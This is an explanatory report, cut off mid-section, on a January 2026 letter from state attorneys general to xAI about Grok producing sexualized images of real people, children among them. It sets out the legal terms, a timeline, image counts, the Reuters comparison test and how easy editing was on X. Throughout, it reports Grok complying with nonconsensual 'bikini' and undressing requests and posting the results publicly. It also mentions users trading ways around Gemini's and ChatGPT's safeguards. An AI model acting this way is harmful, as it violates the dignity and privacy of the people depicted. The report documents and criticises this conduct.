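# Why the attorneys general singled out Grok among AI image generators in January 2026

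## The January 2026 letter and the events behind it

On 23 January 2026 the attorneys general of 31 US states, the District of Columbia and three US territories sent a joint letter to xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. The letter was about sexualized images of real people, some of them children, that users had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Many of the images had appeared publicly on the social network X. The signatories accepted that other companies' software can produce such images, but wrote that Grok "merits special attention". Musk disagreed. His position, as summarized by the trade news site Social Media Today, was that other apps offered the same options and regulators were not pursuing them as vigorously.

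### Grok, X and xAI

Grok is a chatbot that returns text or pictures in response to typed questions and instructions. xAI released it in November 2023 and added image generation in August 2024. People use Grok through its own website and app, or through X, formerly Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. Grok also has an account on X, @Grok. When a user tags that account in a post, the answer appears as a public reply in the thread.

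xAI acquired X in March 2025. In January 2026, then, a single company made the image generator and ran the network on which the images were spreading, so the attorneys general could put all their demands in one letter to one recipient. The corporate names have changed since. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. That is why the defendants in later lawsuits include SpaceX and SpaceXSI as well as X, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press.

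### What an attorney general can do, and the terms in the letter

An attorney general (AG) is the chief law officer of a US state or territory. AGs can investigate companies, warn them to stop a practice, and sue them. Against companies, they usually use state consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. They can use these laws without waiting for one about AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, argued in January 2026 that xAI was violating laws of this kind, as well as laws on privacy and sexual images.

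Nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) are nude or sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. "Revenge porn" is the older name. The Senate Commerce Committee, in a summary of the bill that became the Take It Down Act, attributed much of the NCII online to new AI tools that create lifelike fakes. EFF, a digital rights organization, counts 48 U.S. states with a specific criminal law against distributing NCII.

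Those laws are often narrower than the everyday meaning of the term. Michigan's, for example, covers explicit material and the dissemination of pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). A photo altered to replace a woman's dress with a bikini may well fall outside such a law, and so may an explicit fake that its maker never shares. In their letter, the AGs used NCII more broadly to include pictures that put people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses, so their complaint could cover images that are lawful to make in a given state.

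Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, and the AGs counted AI-generated imagery as CSAM. After AGs campaigned for such laws, many states made it a crime to generate CSAM with AI. National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) quotes the letter on photorealistic images of "very young" people engaged in sexual activity, which are CSAM under any definition, and on images of children in minimal clothing, which may or may not be CSAM depending on the picture and the statute.

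The last term is "nudify tool", which means an app or website whose main purpose is to turn photos of clothed people into nude or sexual ones. The AGs reminded xAI that states and parts of the industry had spent several years trying to curtail these tools. In 2025 North Carolina's AG, Jeff Jackson, pressed search engines, banks and payment companies to stop helping people who create or profit from deepfake NCII. Grok does not fit the definition because it is a general-purpose chatbot, but the AGs complained that people could use it to make the same kinds of images.

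### From Grok Imagine to the letter

xAI brought out Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in August 2025. It had a "spicy" mode that allowed sexual content. On 5 August the journalist Jess Weatherbed reported in The Verge that the video version of this setting had produced nude deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited the article that same month when it and other consumer groups asked officials to investigate.

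The second change came in December 2025, when xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. By the end of that month, a trend had spread on X in which strangers replied to women's ordinary photos of themselves, tagged @Grok and typed something like "put her in a bikini". Grok would then generate an altered photo and post it in the same thread, where the woman's followers could find it. Other users asked for transparent clothing or sexual poses, and some made these requests about photos of children.

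The news media took up the story in the first days of January 2026, and governments followed within about a week:

- 9 January: xAI limits image replies from the @Grok account to paying subscribers.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks access to Grok.
- 12 January: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation.
- 13 January: Eight US senators write to X and other AI companies to ask about nonconsensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images.
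- 14 January: California's AG, Rob Bonta, opens an investigation. The same day, xAI announces a block on using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothing.
- 16 January: Bonta sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal.
- The days before 23 January: Representatives of xAI meet several AGs.
- 23 January: The 35 AGs send their letter.

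The senators had questioned several AI companies, but the AGs wrote only to xAI, after the company had begun to respond. Pennsylvania's AG, Dave Sunday, attended the meeting with xAI and co-wrote the letter afterwards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). In the letter, the AGs thanked xAI for the meeting and acknowledged its new measures, but were concerned that "these efforts may not have completely solved the issues". Several of their offices conceded in press releases that the volume of images appeared to have fallen. By 23 January the argument was therefore partly about whether xAI's fixes worked and would last, and partly about what the company owed people for the weeks before it made them.

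### Signatories and demands

According to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*, four AGs led the effort: Democrats William Tong of Connecticut and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, and Republicans Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah. Jackson and Brown had formed a bipartisan AI task force in 2025, and its members met for the first time the week before the letter went out, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

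The other signatories range politically from Vermont and Washington to Idaho, Oklahoma and Wyoming. The three territories are American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous states, did not sign, though California was already pursuing xAI on its own. Press totals vary slightly. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026) reports that 33 other states joined New York, but the lists the AGs published include 31 states, counting New York.

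The AGs asked xAI to tell them how it would:

- make sure that Grok can no longer produce NCII or CSAM;
- eliminate the images of this kind that it has already produced;
- suspend the users who created them and, where appropriate, report those users to the authorities;
- give X users control over whether Grok can edit their content.

The details make these demands stricter than they first look. A filter against nudity would not satisfy the demand for prevention, because the AGs also included bikinis, underwear and suggestive poses. They also wanted assurance that the new safeguards did more than put the creation of NCII behind a paywall, which was a fair description of what xAI had done to the @Grok account on 9 January. State AG Report lists the requirement that safeguards reduce harmful output across the whole platform as a fifth demand. On user control, the AGs wanted X users to have,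 at a minimum, an easy way to stop @Grok from replying to their posts or from editing their pictures at someone else's request. That would give the person in the photo a say before an edit happens, whereas a takedown request helps only afterwards.

xAI could not have met all of these demands by switching off image editing altogether. It would still have had to remove the existing images and act against the users who had made them. The AGs were explicit that shutting off the tools was not enough. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a law firm's commentary, quotes them telling xAI that, having created these tools and let them run rampant, "you must do more than disable their use". They also complained that X had failed to act on users' requests to take down nonconsensual images.

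The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish NCII and requires platforms to remove it when the person shown asks, but the removal duty became enforceable only in May 2026. In January the AGs could urge xAI to honor such requests and remind it that the duty was coming, but no federal removal rule was yet in force. EFF argues that the act's takedown system threatens free expression, privacy and due process without doing much about the problem itself.

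### Legal status

The letter demanded information and action from xAI. It was not a lawsuit, and it imposed no penalty and made no finding that xAI had broken the law. Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, describes it only as a request that xAI inform the AGs of its further plans. AGs can compel answers with a subpoena, and a company that ignores one can be taken to court, but a company that ignores a letter risks only whatever the AGs decide to do next.

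Tong said the signatories were prepared "to pursue all available legal remedies should this online abuse continue", according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026). The letter was milder. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the AGs told xAI that "it is your obligation to comply with the law". Their offices said that Grok's output "may violate" state and federal laws on NCII and CSAM.

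Kelley Drye's lawyers noted that most of the signatory states had not announced a formal investigation of xAI. In their view, AGs write letters like this one to draw public attention and change a company's behavior, even where they have no clear path to an enforcement action. That seems right in general, but at least one signatory, Arizona AG Kris Mayes, had also recently opened an investigation. California had gone the furthest. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* goes on in its full title to demand that the company "Halt Illegal Actions Immediately", while the 35 AGs did not jointly accuse xAI of acting illegally.

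The facts in the letter came largely from published reports about Grok, and Wisconsin's office was the most careful to say so. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) attributes the claim that Grok made such images public at the click of a button to "media reports", and begins the claim about images of children with "It is alleged". The joint letter is good evidence of what 35 attorneys general believed and wanted in January 2026. The reporting and research behind it are better evidence of how Grok worked and how many images it made.

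Some of the best-known lines from that week come from individual attorneys general's statements rather than the letter. Jackson said in his press release that the use of Grok to demean women was "entirely predictable", and Sunday made much the same point in his, comparing safeguards to guardrails that should go up before a car crash. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, said in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* that X had "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography. The joint letter, which officials of both parties had to sign, is more guarded than Schwalb's statement, which was made for his office alone. In the version that the news organization CNHI quotes, Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design".

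The signatories also differed in their views of xAI. Tong said that Musk and the company had "unleashed this monster". Sunday, who helped write the letter, called xAI an "industry pioneer and leader" and said its willingness to meet had encouraged him. On 23 November 2026, two of the 35 offices, Virginia's and Oregon's, sued Musk's companies under their states' consumer protection statutes.

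## What "special attention" meant, and how Grok compared with other generators

The attorneys general gave reasons for writing to xAI alone about pictures that many companies' software can make. Some concerned what Grok had already done. Others concerned xAI's influence over the rest of the industry and would have applied even if Grok had been no more permissive than its rivals.

### The argument in the letter

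The passages that CNHI's *Pa.’s Sunday joins AGs’ call on Musk’s xAI to disable chatbot* and Social Media Today quote add up to an argument of roughly this form:

1. Other companies are "also responsible for allowing NCII creation", and individual wrongdoers use their tools to make it.
2. Grok "promoted and facilitated" both the production of such images and their public dissemination.
3. Grok made it all "as easy as the click of a button".
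4. xAI is a market leader and, alone among the major AI labs, connects these tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. The steps it takes will set benchmarks for the industry.
5. Therefore Grok "merits special attention".

The AGs began by saying they were concerned about NCII "wherever it is made or found", as quoted in National Law Review, and Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday called on xAI "and all tech companies" to lead by example. Their claim was therefore that Grok was worse than the alternatives in certain respects, or mattered more, not that it was the only source of the problem. Refuting that claim would take evidence that the other chatbots produced such images as readily and spread them as widely. Examples from ChatGPT or Gemini are not enough, because the AGs had already granted that such examples exist.

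The concession means that the letter does not blame Grok alone for the images. It also does not follow from the argument that xAI had broken the law. A chatbot could be the largest public source of bikini edits in a state where making them is legal, while a small nudify site could break the law every day without coming to the attention of 35 attorneys general.

The premise about market leadership is the weakest, because one could call OpenAI or Google a market leader with at least as much reason. The AGs also pointed to the "tens of billions of dollars" that xAI was investing in AI, in a passage that the Oklahoma Attorney General reproduces, but its rivals were spending on that scale too. Size and spending are reasons to expect a company to do better, but they don't explain why the AGs wrote to xAI first.

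The claim that xAI was unique in tying its tools to a social network also needs qualification, because Meta develops AI models and owns Facebook and Instagram. The claim holds up if "connecting these tools directly" means something as specific as the @Grok account and its public replies. The argument therefore rests mainly on how readily Grok produced the images and how many of them reached the public.

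### Nudify sites, open-weight models and other chatbots

Nudify services were the most obvious alternative to Grok. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 of them, which are built on open-source models and let people without technical skills alter any photo within minutes. It also counts more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a study by Gibson and colleagues of 20 nudification websites, whose features ranged from undressing people to showing them in sexual positions.

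Many of these services run on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can download such a model, run it on a private computer and remove its safeguards. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, cites earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues, who found that most deepfake models shared online derive from Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of image models. They also found that users target a particular person with a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on pictures of that person.

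A developer of open-weight models has also been sued. In July 2026 the plaintiffs in a class action against xAI added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained its models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that the models became the basis for nudify apps.

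The remaining alternatives were general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, and Meta AI, which runs on Meta's Llama models. These are the closest comparison to Grok because large companies offer them to the general public for ordinary uses, as xAI offers Grok.

The case for giving Grok special attention has to rest on how easily and how often it made sexualized pictures, and on who could see them. Its typical picture was less explicit than those from nudify sites, which exist to produce nudity. Much of what the @Grok account posted in early January showed people in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing.

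### The same request to different chatbots

The best direct comparison is a Reuters test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up background stories in which the subject was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. In some, the subject was shy or had survived abuse.

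The reporters ran the first 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, just as X was announcing new restrictions. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 cases, or 82%. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had told it the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, after the attorneys general had sent their letter, the reporters ran 43 more prompts and got sexualized images from 29 of them, or 67%. Many of the failures were not clear refusals. Grok sometimes returned a generic error or a picture of somebody else, and it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

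The reporters then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same prompts. None produced an image, and they typically returned warnings about consent.

X's audience cannot explain this large difference, because the reporters used the Grok chatbot directly rather than the public account. The result therefore reflects the model and its safeguards. It probably understates how permissive Grok was at the start of the month, before xAI added any restrictions.

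The test has limits, though. The article gives the number of prompts for Grok but not for its rivals. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so we can't compare the chatbots on those. More importantly, the reporters often said that the subject did not consent. That makes Grok's results look very bad, but it also gives a rival's safeguards an easy cue for refusing. Someone who wants a bikini picture of a coworker is unlikely to mention that the coworker objects, so the refusals do not show that ChatGPT and Gemini would have refused a request that left this out.

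Google's and OpenAI's chatbots did not always refuse such requests. In December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using them to turn photos of fully clothed women into "bikini deepfakes". *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes one of WIRED's examples, a Reddit thread titled "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", where users traded prompts and techniques. In another, a Reddit user asked for a photo of a woman in a sari to be changed so that she wore a bikini, and someone soon posted the result. Reddit later took down the community where this happened, which was dedicated to getting around AI safety measures, for breaking the site's rules, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026).

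The two reports are compatible because Reuters tested what happened when ordinary users made blunt requests, while WIRED looked at what people could get when they shared methods. The title of the Reddit thread suggests that getting such images did not always take much skill. Still, people had gathered there to swap techniques, which Grok's users did not need to do. *Grok Unleashed Updated*, by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, found that Grok made its images in response to "simple and straightforward user prompts" without users having to circumvent anything.

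Other, weaker evidence points the same way. When Bloomberg's reporters tried ChatGPT for an article on Grok in early January, it told them it could not edit photos of real people into "sexualised attire". Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told them that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were making a good-faith effort to prevent such content, while xAI was "more of a free-for-all". The same article, reprinted as The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), mentions that OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, so xAI was not the only company willing to produce erotica. But OpenAI had a policy against using people's likenesses without consent in ways that could deceive.

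Michigan Public (2026) reported one account of why an offender chose Grok. A lawyer for the plaintiffs in the class action said police had told one plaintiff that her stepfather used Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other AI models did. The account had passed through at least two people, including a lawyer suing xAI, before it was published. It is consistent with the Reuters result but would be weak evidence alone.

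Musk's reply that other apps offered the same options is therefore true of nudify sites but only partly true of the major chatbots. By January 2026, people could get bikini deepfakes from at least two of xAI's main rivals. But in the one published test that gave all of these chatbots the same plain requests, only Grok produced bikini deepfakes.

### Three counts of Grok's public output

The attorneys general also wrote that Grok was enabling harm "at an enormous scale". Three groups of researchers had already measured that scale by counting images that the @Grok account had posted on X. Two of the groups published their results the day before the letter.

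Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, produced the first count. She analyzed the account's images over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualized. At least one signatory, the Illinois Attorney General, cited her hourly figure on the day of the letter, in *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

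*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts between 31 December and 8 January, or about 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in that period, according to data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. To estimate the share that was sexualized, the journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images that contained women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and the team checked a selection by hand. They called the estimate conservative.

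The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made in the eleven days from 29 December. Using an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the extrapolated total as 3,002,712. The definition was broad. It covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images suggesting sexual fluids, and images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

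Since the three counts cover different lengths of time, hourly rates are the easiest way to compare them:

| Count | Period | Hours | Sexualized images | Per hour | Share of Grok's images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh | 5–6 January | 24 | about 161,000 | 6,700 | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues (women only) | 31 December–8 January | 216 | at least 1.8 million | 8,300 | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 264 | about 3 million | 11,400 | 65% |

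The hourly rates are closer together than the shares. The highest rate is 1.7 times the lowest, which is reasonably close given that the three teams used different definitions and periods. But Oh has the highest share and the lowest rate, which needs explaining.

The figures differ partly because the teams counted different things. The Times figure leaves out men, and the journalists tried to err on the low side. Oh's category, "sexually suggestive or nudifying", was not limited to women. For *Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics report, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. Multiplying the two gives about 43% for women alone, close to the Times's 41%, although most of Bouchaud's images date from before the peak.

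Different definitions probably don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of Grok's output, the total would have been about 7,900 an hour. The Times's total averages about 20,400 an hour, and the CCDH's about 17,500. Either 5 January was an unusually quiet day during the surge, or Oh's collection included only part of what Grok posted, or her 85% came from a different set of images. If she missed a lot of ordinary pictures, her percentage is too high, but her count of sexualized images could still be about right. Against the Times's average total, 6,700 an hour would be about a third of Grok's output. Her hourly count is safer to rely on than her 85%.

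The CCDH's estimate for children is based on far fewer images. Its researchers found 101 sexualized images in the sample that appeared to show children, and scaled this up to 23,338, or about 88 an hour. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age add more uncertainty, since it is often hard to tell from a generated picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

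None of the three teams measured consent. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its 3 million includes images Grok generated from text alone, with no real person in them, as well as edits of real photos. Some people also asked for sexualized pictures of themselves. By 9 January, a sizable part of the visible feed seemed to come from adult content creators trying to profit from the attention, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. When the AGs wrote about NCII "at an enormous scale", the available numbers were for all sexualized images, and the number of nonconsensual ones was lower by an unknown amount.

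Attempts to count nonconsensual images directly have given much smaller figures. Copyleaks, a company that makes AI-detection software, estimated about one a minute, or 60 an hour, on 31 December, the day the surge began, and called this estimate conservative. It covers only the part of the image stream that Copyleaks was watching.

Fontana and colleagues did the most careful work of this kind, but on a later period. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analyzed some 50,000 in which it had generated an image. They used an AI model to check whether the user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3% of those analyzed. We cannot apply this 3% to early January, because xAI introduced its restrictions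 before the study period. But the drop from 2,643 to about 1,500 is a reason to be cautious about any count that depends mostly on a classifier, even if the CCDH's classifier had an easier task because it only had to recognize revealing clothes and sexual poses.

Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust the CCDH for that reason can use the Times figure, which comes from separate data and a narrower definition and still amounts to more than 8,000 sexualized images of women an hour.

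### How far ahead of the nudify sites

A large number alone does not show that Grok was worse than the alternatives, so people have mostly relied on another part of Oh's analysis for that comparison. Over the same 24 hours, "the other top five websites for such content" averaged 79 new AI undressing images an hour, according to The Star's reprint.

This sentence has two possible meanings. If the five sites together produced 79 images an hour, Grok produced about 85 times as many. If each site averaged 79, they produced 395 in total, and Grok produced about 17 times as many.

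Other outlets mostly chose the first reading. heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* gives "almost 100 times" as many as five other platforms combined, rounding up from 85. TechSpot also used the word "combined". In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X may have become the leading platform for non-consensual deepfakes*, specialized websites "averaged only 79 new images per hour", which fits either reading. All three were retelling Bloomberg's article and cite no separate explanation from Oh, so they don't make the combined reading more likely. It may be right, but Oh's published figures don't settle it. They do support the claim that Grok posted at least 17 times as many images as the five sites together.

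Some outlets got the main figure wrong too. Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, and Social Media Today wrote of more than 6,000 a day. Both understate Oh's result by a factor of about 24. This error reverses the comparison, because 6,700 a day is only 279 an hour, fewer than the five sites would have produced together if each averaged 79.

Conger and colleagues also compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes that closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. At the Times's rate, Grok would have passed 43,000 items in a little over five hours. This gives a sense of the speed, but the forum held sexual videos that its members had built up over years, while Grok's images were stills, many of them of people in swimwear.

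### What the public counts leave out

Researchers could count Grok's images because the @Grok account posted them publicly. ChatGPT, Gemini and most nudify apps deliver images privately to the user, and open-weight models leave no trace outside the user's own computer. If outsiders can count nearly all of one source's images and almost none of the others', that source will look far bigger even if it isn't.

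This is a serious problem for any claim about total production. *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported research finding that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 alone. Nobody knows how many of them made an image. If one visitor in four had made one, the sites would have produced about 8,300 images an hour throughout that month, the same as the Times's rate for Grok at its peak. The one in four is just an illustration, and the visitor figure was more than two years old when the attorneys general wrote. Still, the calculation shows that private production elsewhere could easily have been on the same scale as Grok's public production, and could have gone on for much longer.

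The three counts also miss Grok's private output. People used its app and website to make sexual images and videos that never appeared on X. WIRED's reporters found some of these through Google's search results, and these were more disturbing than the public ones, according to heise. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove CSAM from the internet, reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, as Indicator noted. One Telegram user complained that the public requests on X would ruin things for people making Grok fakes in private groups. The counts therefore understate the output of both Grok and the nudify services, though probably by more for the nudify services.

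The attorneys general singled Grok out for both producing images and disseminating them publicly. Public posts are the right measure of dissemination, and nobody has produced evidence that another generator came close to Grok by that measure. The evidence does not show, however, that Grok produced more images than the nudify services did.

Some of the abuse on X did not involve Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh wrote for the research group AlgorithmWatch that the problem of nonconsensual AI images on X "goes much further than Grok" and that X had blocked the group's research on it. X is therefore poorly placed to complain that researchers measured only the part of the problem they could see.

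The number of bad pictures Grok produced also depends on the size of X's audience and on publicity, as well as on Grok's design. A chatbot that reaches hundreds of millions of people will produce more bad pictures than an equally permissive one with a thousand users. After Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, Grok's total output rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next.

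The Reuters test answers this best because it measured the response to each request, which does not depend on how many other people are making requests. AI Forensics also found some evidence on X itself. About half of the images in its sample from late December showed people in minimal attire, but by 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%. A change in safeguards seems the most likely explanation, although X had meanwhile limited image generation to paying users and the fashion for bikini requests may have been fading. Still, such a large fall suggests that xAI had a good deal of control over what Grok made.

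Adjusting for the number of users makes sense when judging how careless xAI was. An official deciding which company to write to first has less reason to adjust, because X's popularity doesn't reduce the harm to the people in the pictures. The AGs cited the size of X's audience as one of their reasons for concern.

### The charge of selective targeting

Musk presented the criticism of X as part of a wider push for censorship. His complaint about unequal treatment can mean either that the attorneys general ignored other companies or that they targeted xAI for political reasons.

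The AGs had also raised concerns about other tools. In August 2025, four months before the surge on X, a coalition of AGs wrote to search engines and payment companies about deepfake NCII. In the letter to the search engines, quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), they complained that queries such as "undress apps" brought up no warnings and led users straight to the tools and to lists of the best ones. A separate audit supports this: searches for "nudify" and similar terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing turned up at least one path to a nudify app in the first 20 results. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the AGs wanted search companies to treat such queries as they already treated searches about suicide or bomb-making, and payment companies to stop serving sellers of the tools.

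Those letters were aimed at the businesses that nudify services depend on. AGs had also written to xAI's main competitors, though about chatbots in general. Bonifield reported in The Verge (*State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*) that the AGs had given Meta, Google, OpenAI and others until 16 January 2026, a week before the letter to xAI, to respond to demands for more safety measures, and had warned them that their products might be violating state laws.

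The eight US senators who wrote on 13 January questioned more companies than the 35 AGs did, addressing the heads of Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. They cited WIRED's findings about Google's and OpenAI's chatbots alongside the requests to Grok. They asked each company whether its rules covered sexualized images that stop short of nudity, how it blocked such edits, and how it kept users from making money from them. They also told the companies to preserve their internal records on the subject. The senators did not write to OpenAI, even though WIRED had named its chatbot. They wrote mainly to companies that run social platforms, so we cannot infer from their choice of recipients how they ranked the image generators.

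Political hostility to Musk may have motivated some of the signatories, but it is a poor explanation for the whole group. All eight senators and most of the 35 AGs were Democrats. But Republicans helped lead the AGs' effort, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice's press release also lists Kansas, Kentucky and both Dakotas, which also had Republican AGs.

Musk has a point about Google and OpenAI. WIRED's report had been public for a month when the 35 AGs addressed their demands about this kind of image to xAI alone. The differences in the Reuters test and in public output are good reasons to put xAI first, but they don't justify leaving out its rivals. The AGs could have sent those companies a shorter letter asking how the bikini deepfakes had got past their safeguards.

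In at least one respect, Grok got gentler treatment than the nudify apps. Apple and Google prohibit apps that generate such images and had removed similar apps by other developers from their stores. When the CCDH published its count on 22 January, Grok and X were still available in both stores, even though 28 women's groups and other advocacy organizations had called on the two companies to act.

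## One-click image editing

The attorneys general numbered their two charges against Grok, and the second, as CNHI quotes it, was that Grok "made it all as easy as the click of a button". They thus treated the ease of making sexualized images as a separate complaint, one they could have made even if xAI had never promoted such images.

Friction means the steps, costs and checks a person must go through to get or publish an image. Some friction is accidental, like having to search for a website, and some is deliberate, like an age check.

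One argument for holding xAI responsible for making image editing too easy is that xAI decided how many steps it took to alter a stranger's photo, and users could not change that. Another is that removing steps should lead to more altered images, even if X's users are no worse than anyone else, because some people give up or think better of it at each step. Researchers have barely tested this second claim for this kind of image.

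### The steps, tool by tool

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps in the older way of making a sexualized fake: getting hold of a tool, finding and uploading a photo of the person, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. They argue that X combines these into one step. The table also covers payment, accounts, consent and refusals, which their list omits but which matter when comparing Grok with the alternatives. The table's Grok columns describe early January 2026, before xAI put image replies behind a paywall.

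| Step | @Grok tag on X | Edit button on X | Grok app or website | Typical nudify site | Rival assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the tool | Already in X | Already on the photo | Separate app or site | Search, link or known address | Separate app or site |
| Paying | Free, with daily limits | Free, with daily limits | Free | Free trial, then about $1 an image | Often free |
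| Opening an account | Existing X account | Existing X account | Usually a login | Sometimes none | Usually a login |
| Getting the photo | Already in the thread | Already in the post | Upload | Upload | Upload |
| Confirming consent | No check | No check | No check | No real check | No check, but refusals mention consent |
| Passing a refusal filter | Weak filter | Weak filter | Weak filter | Undressing is the product | Strong filter, with gaps |
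| Publishing | Automatic | One more choice | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step |

The edit button reached the web version of X around Christmas 2025. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how it worked. A user hovered over any picture, clicked an icon in the corner and typed a change, and Grok returned the new version in seconds. The feature was on by default, and the person who had posted the picture got no notice and could not opt out. Some users suggested posting pictures as GIFs, which the button did not cover, although this made them look worse. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that "a deluge of complaints" followed the button's arrival.

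Tagging @Grok was about as easy. Grok could return up to four images in three to five seconds, according to Baltimore's lawsuit against Musk's companies, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026).

When a user tagged Grok, its answer appeared in public automatically. The edit button opened a menu with options to publish the result as a new post or as a reply, according to the games and technology site 80 Level, so the user still had to choose to publish it. The early-January counts of the @Grok account's posts therefore probably measure images made by tagging far better than those made with the button. Nobody outside the company knows how many images people made with the button and kept to themselves.

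Nudify sites are also very easy to use. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 181 of them that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Most offered some free images and then charged as little as $1 per image. Of the 163 that people in Britain could reach on 1 April 2026, two verified that users were adults.

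*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification sites step by step. Four never required a login, even from paying customers, and 12 let people sign in with a Google account. None checked whether the person in the photo had agreed. Seven stated that this person should be an adult, but only in the terms of service.

Grok therefore had little advantage over nudify sites on payment, accounts or consent. Its advantage was that it made it easier to find a tool, get a photo and publish the result. The first of these may be the most important. People have to seek out nudify sites, and ISD found that about half the visits to the ten largest were direct, with another quarter coming from search engines. An X user who had never thought of altering a photo already had the account, the tool and the picture on the same screen. This makes a large difference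 to someone acting on impulse, but less to a determined person, who could reach a nudify site within minutes.

### The friction xAI had used before

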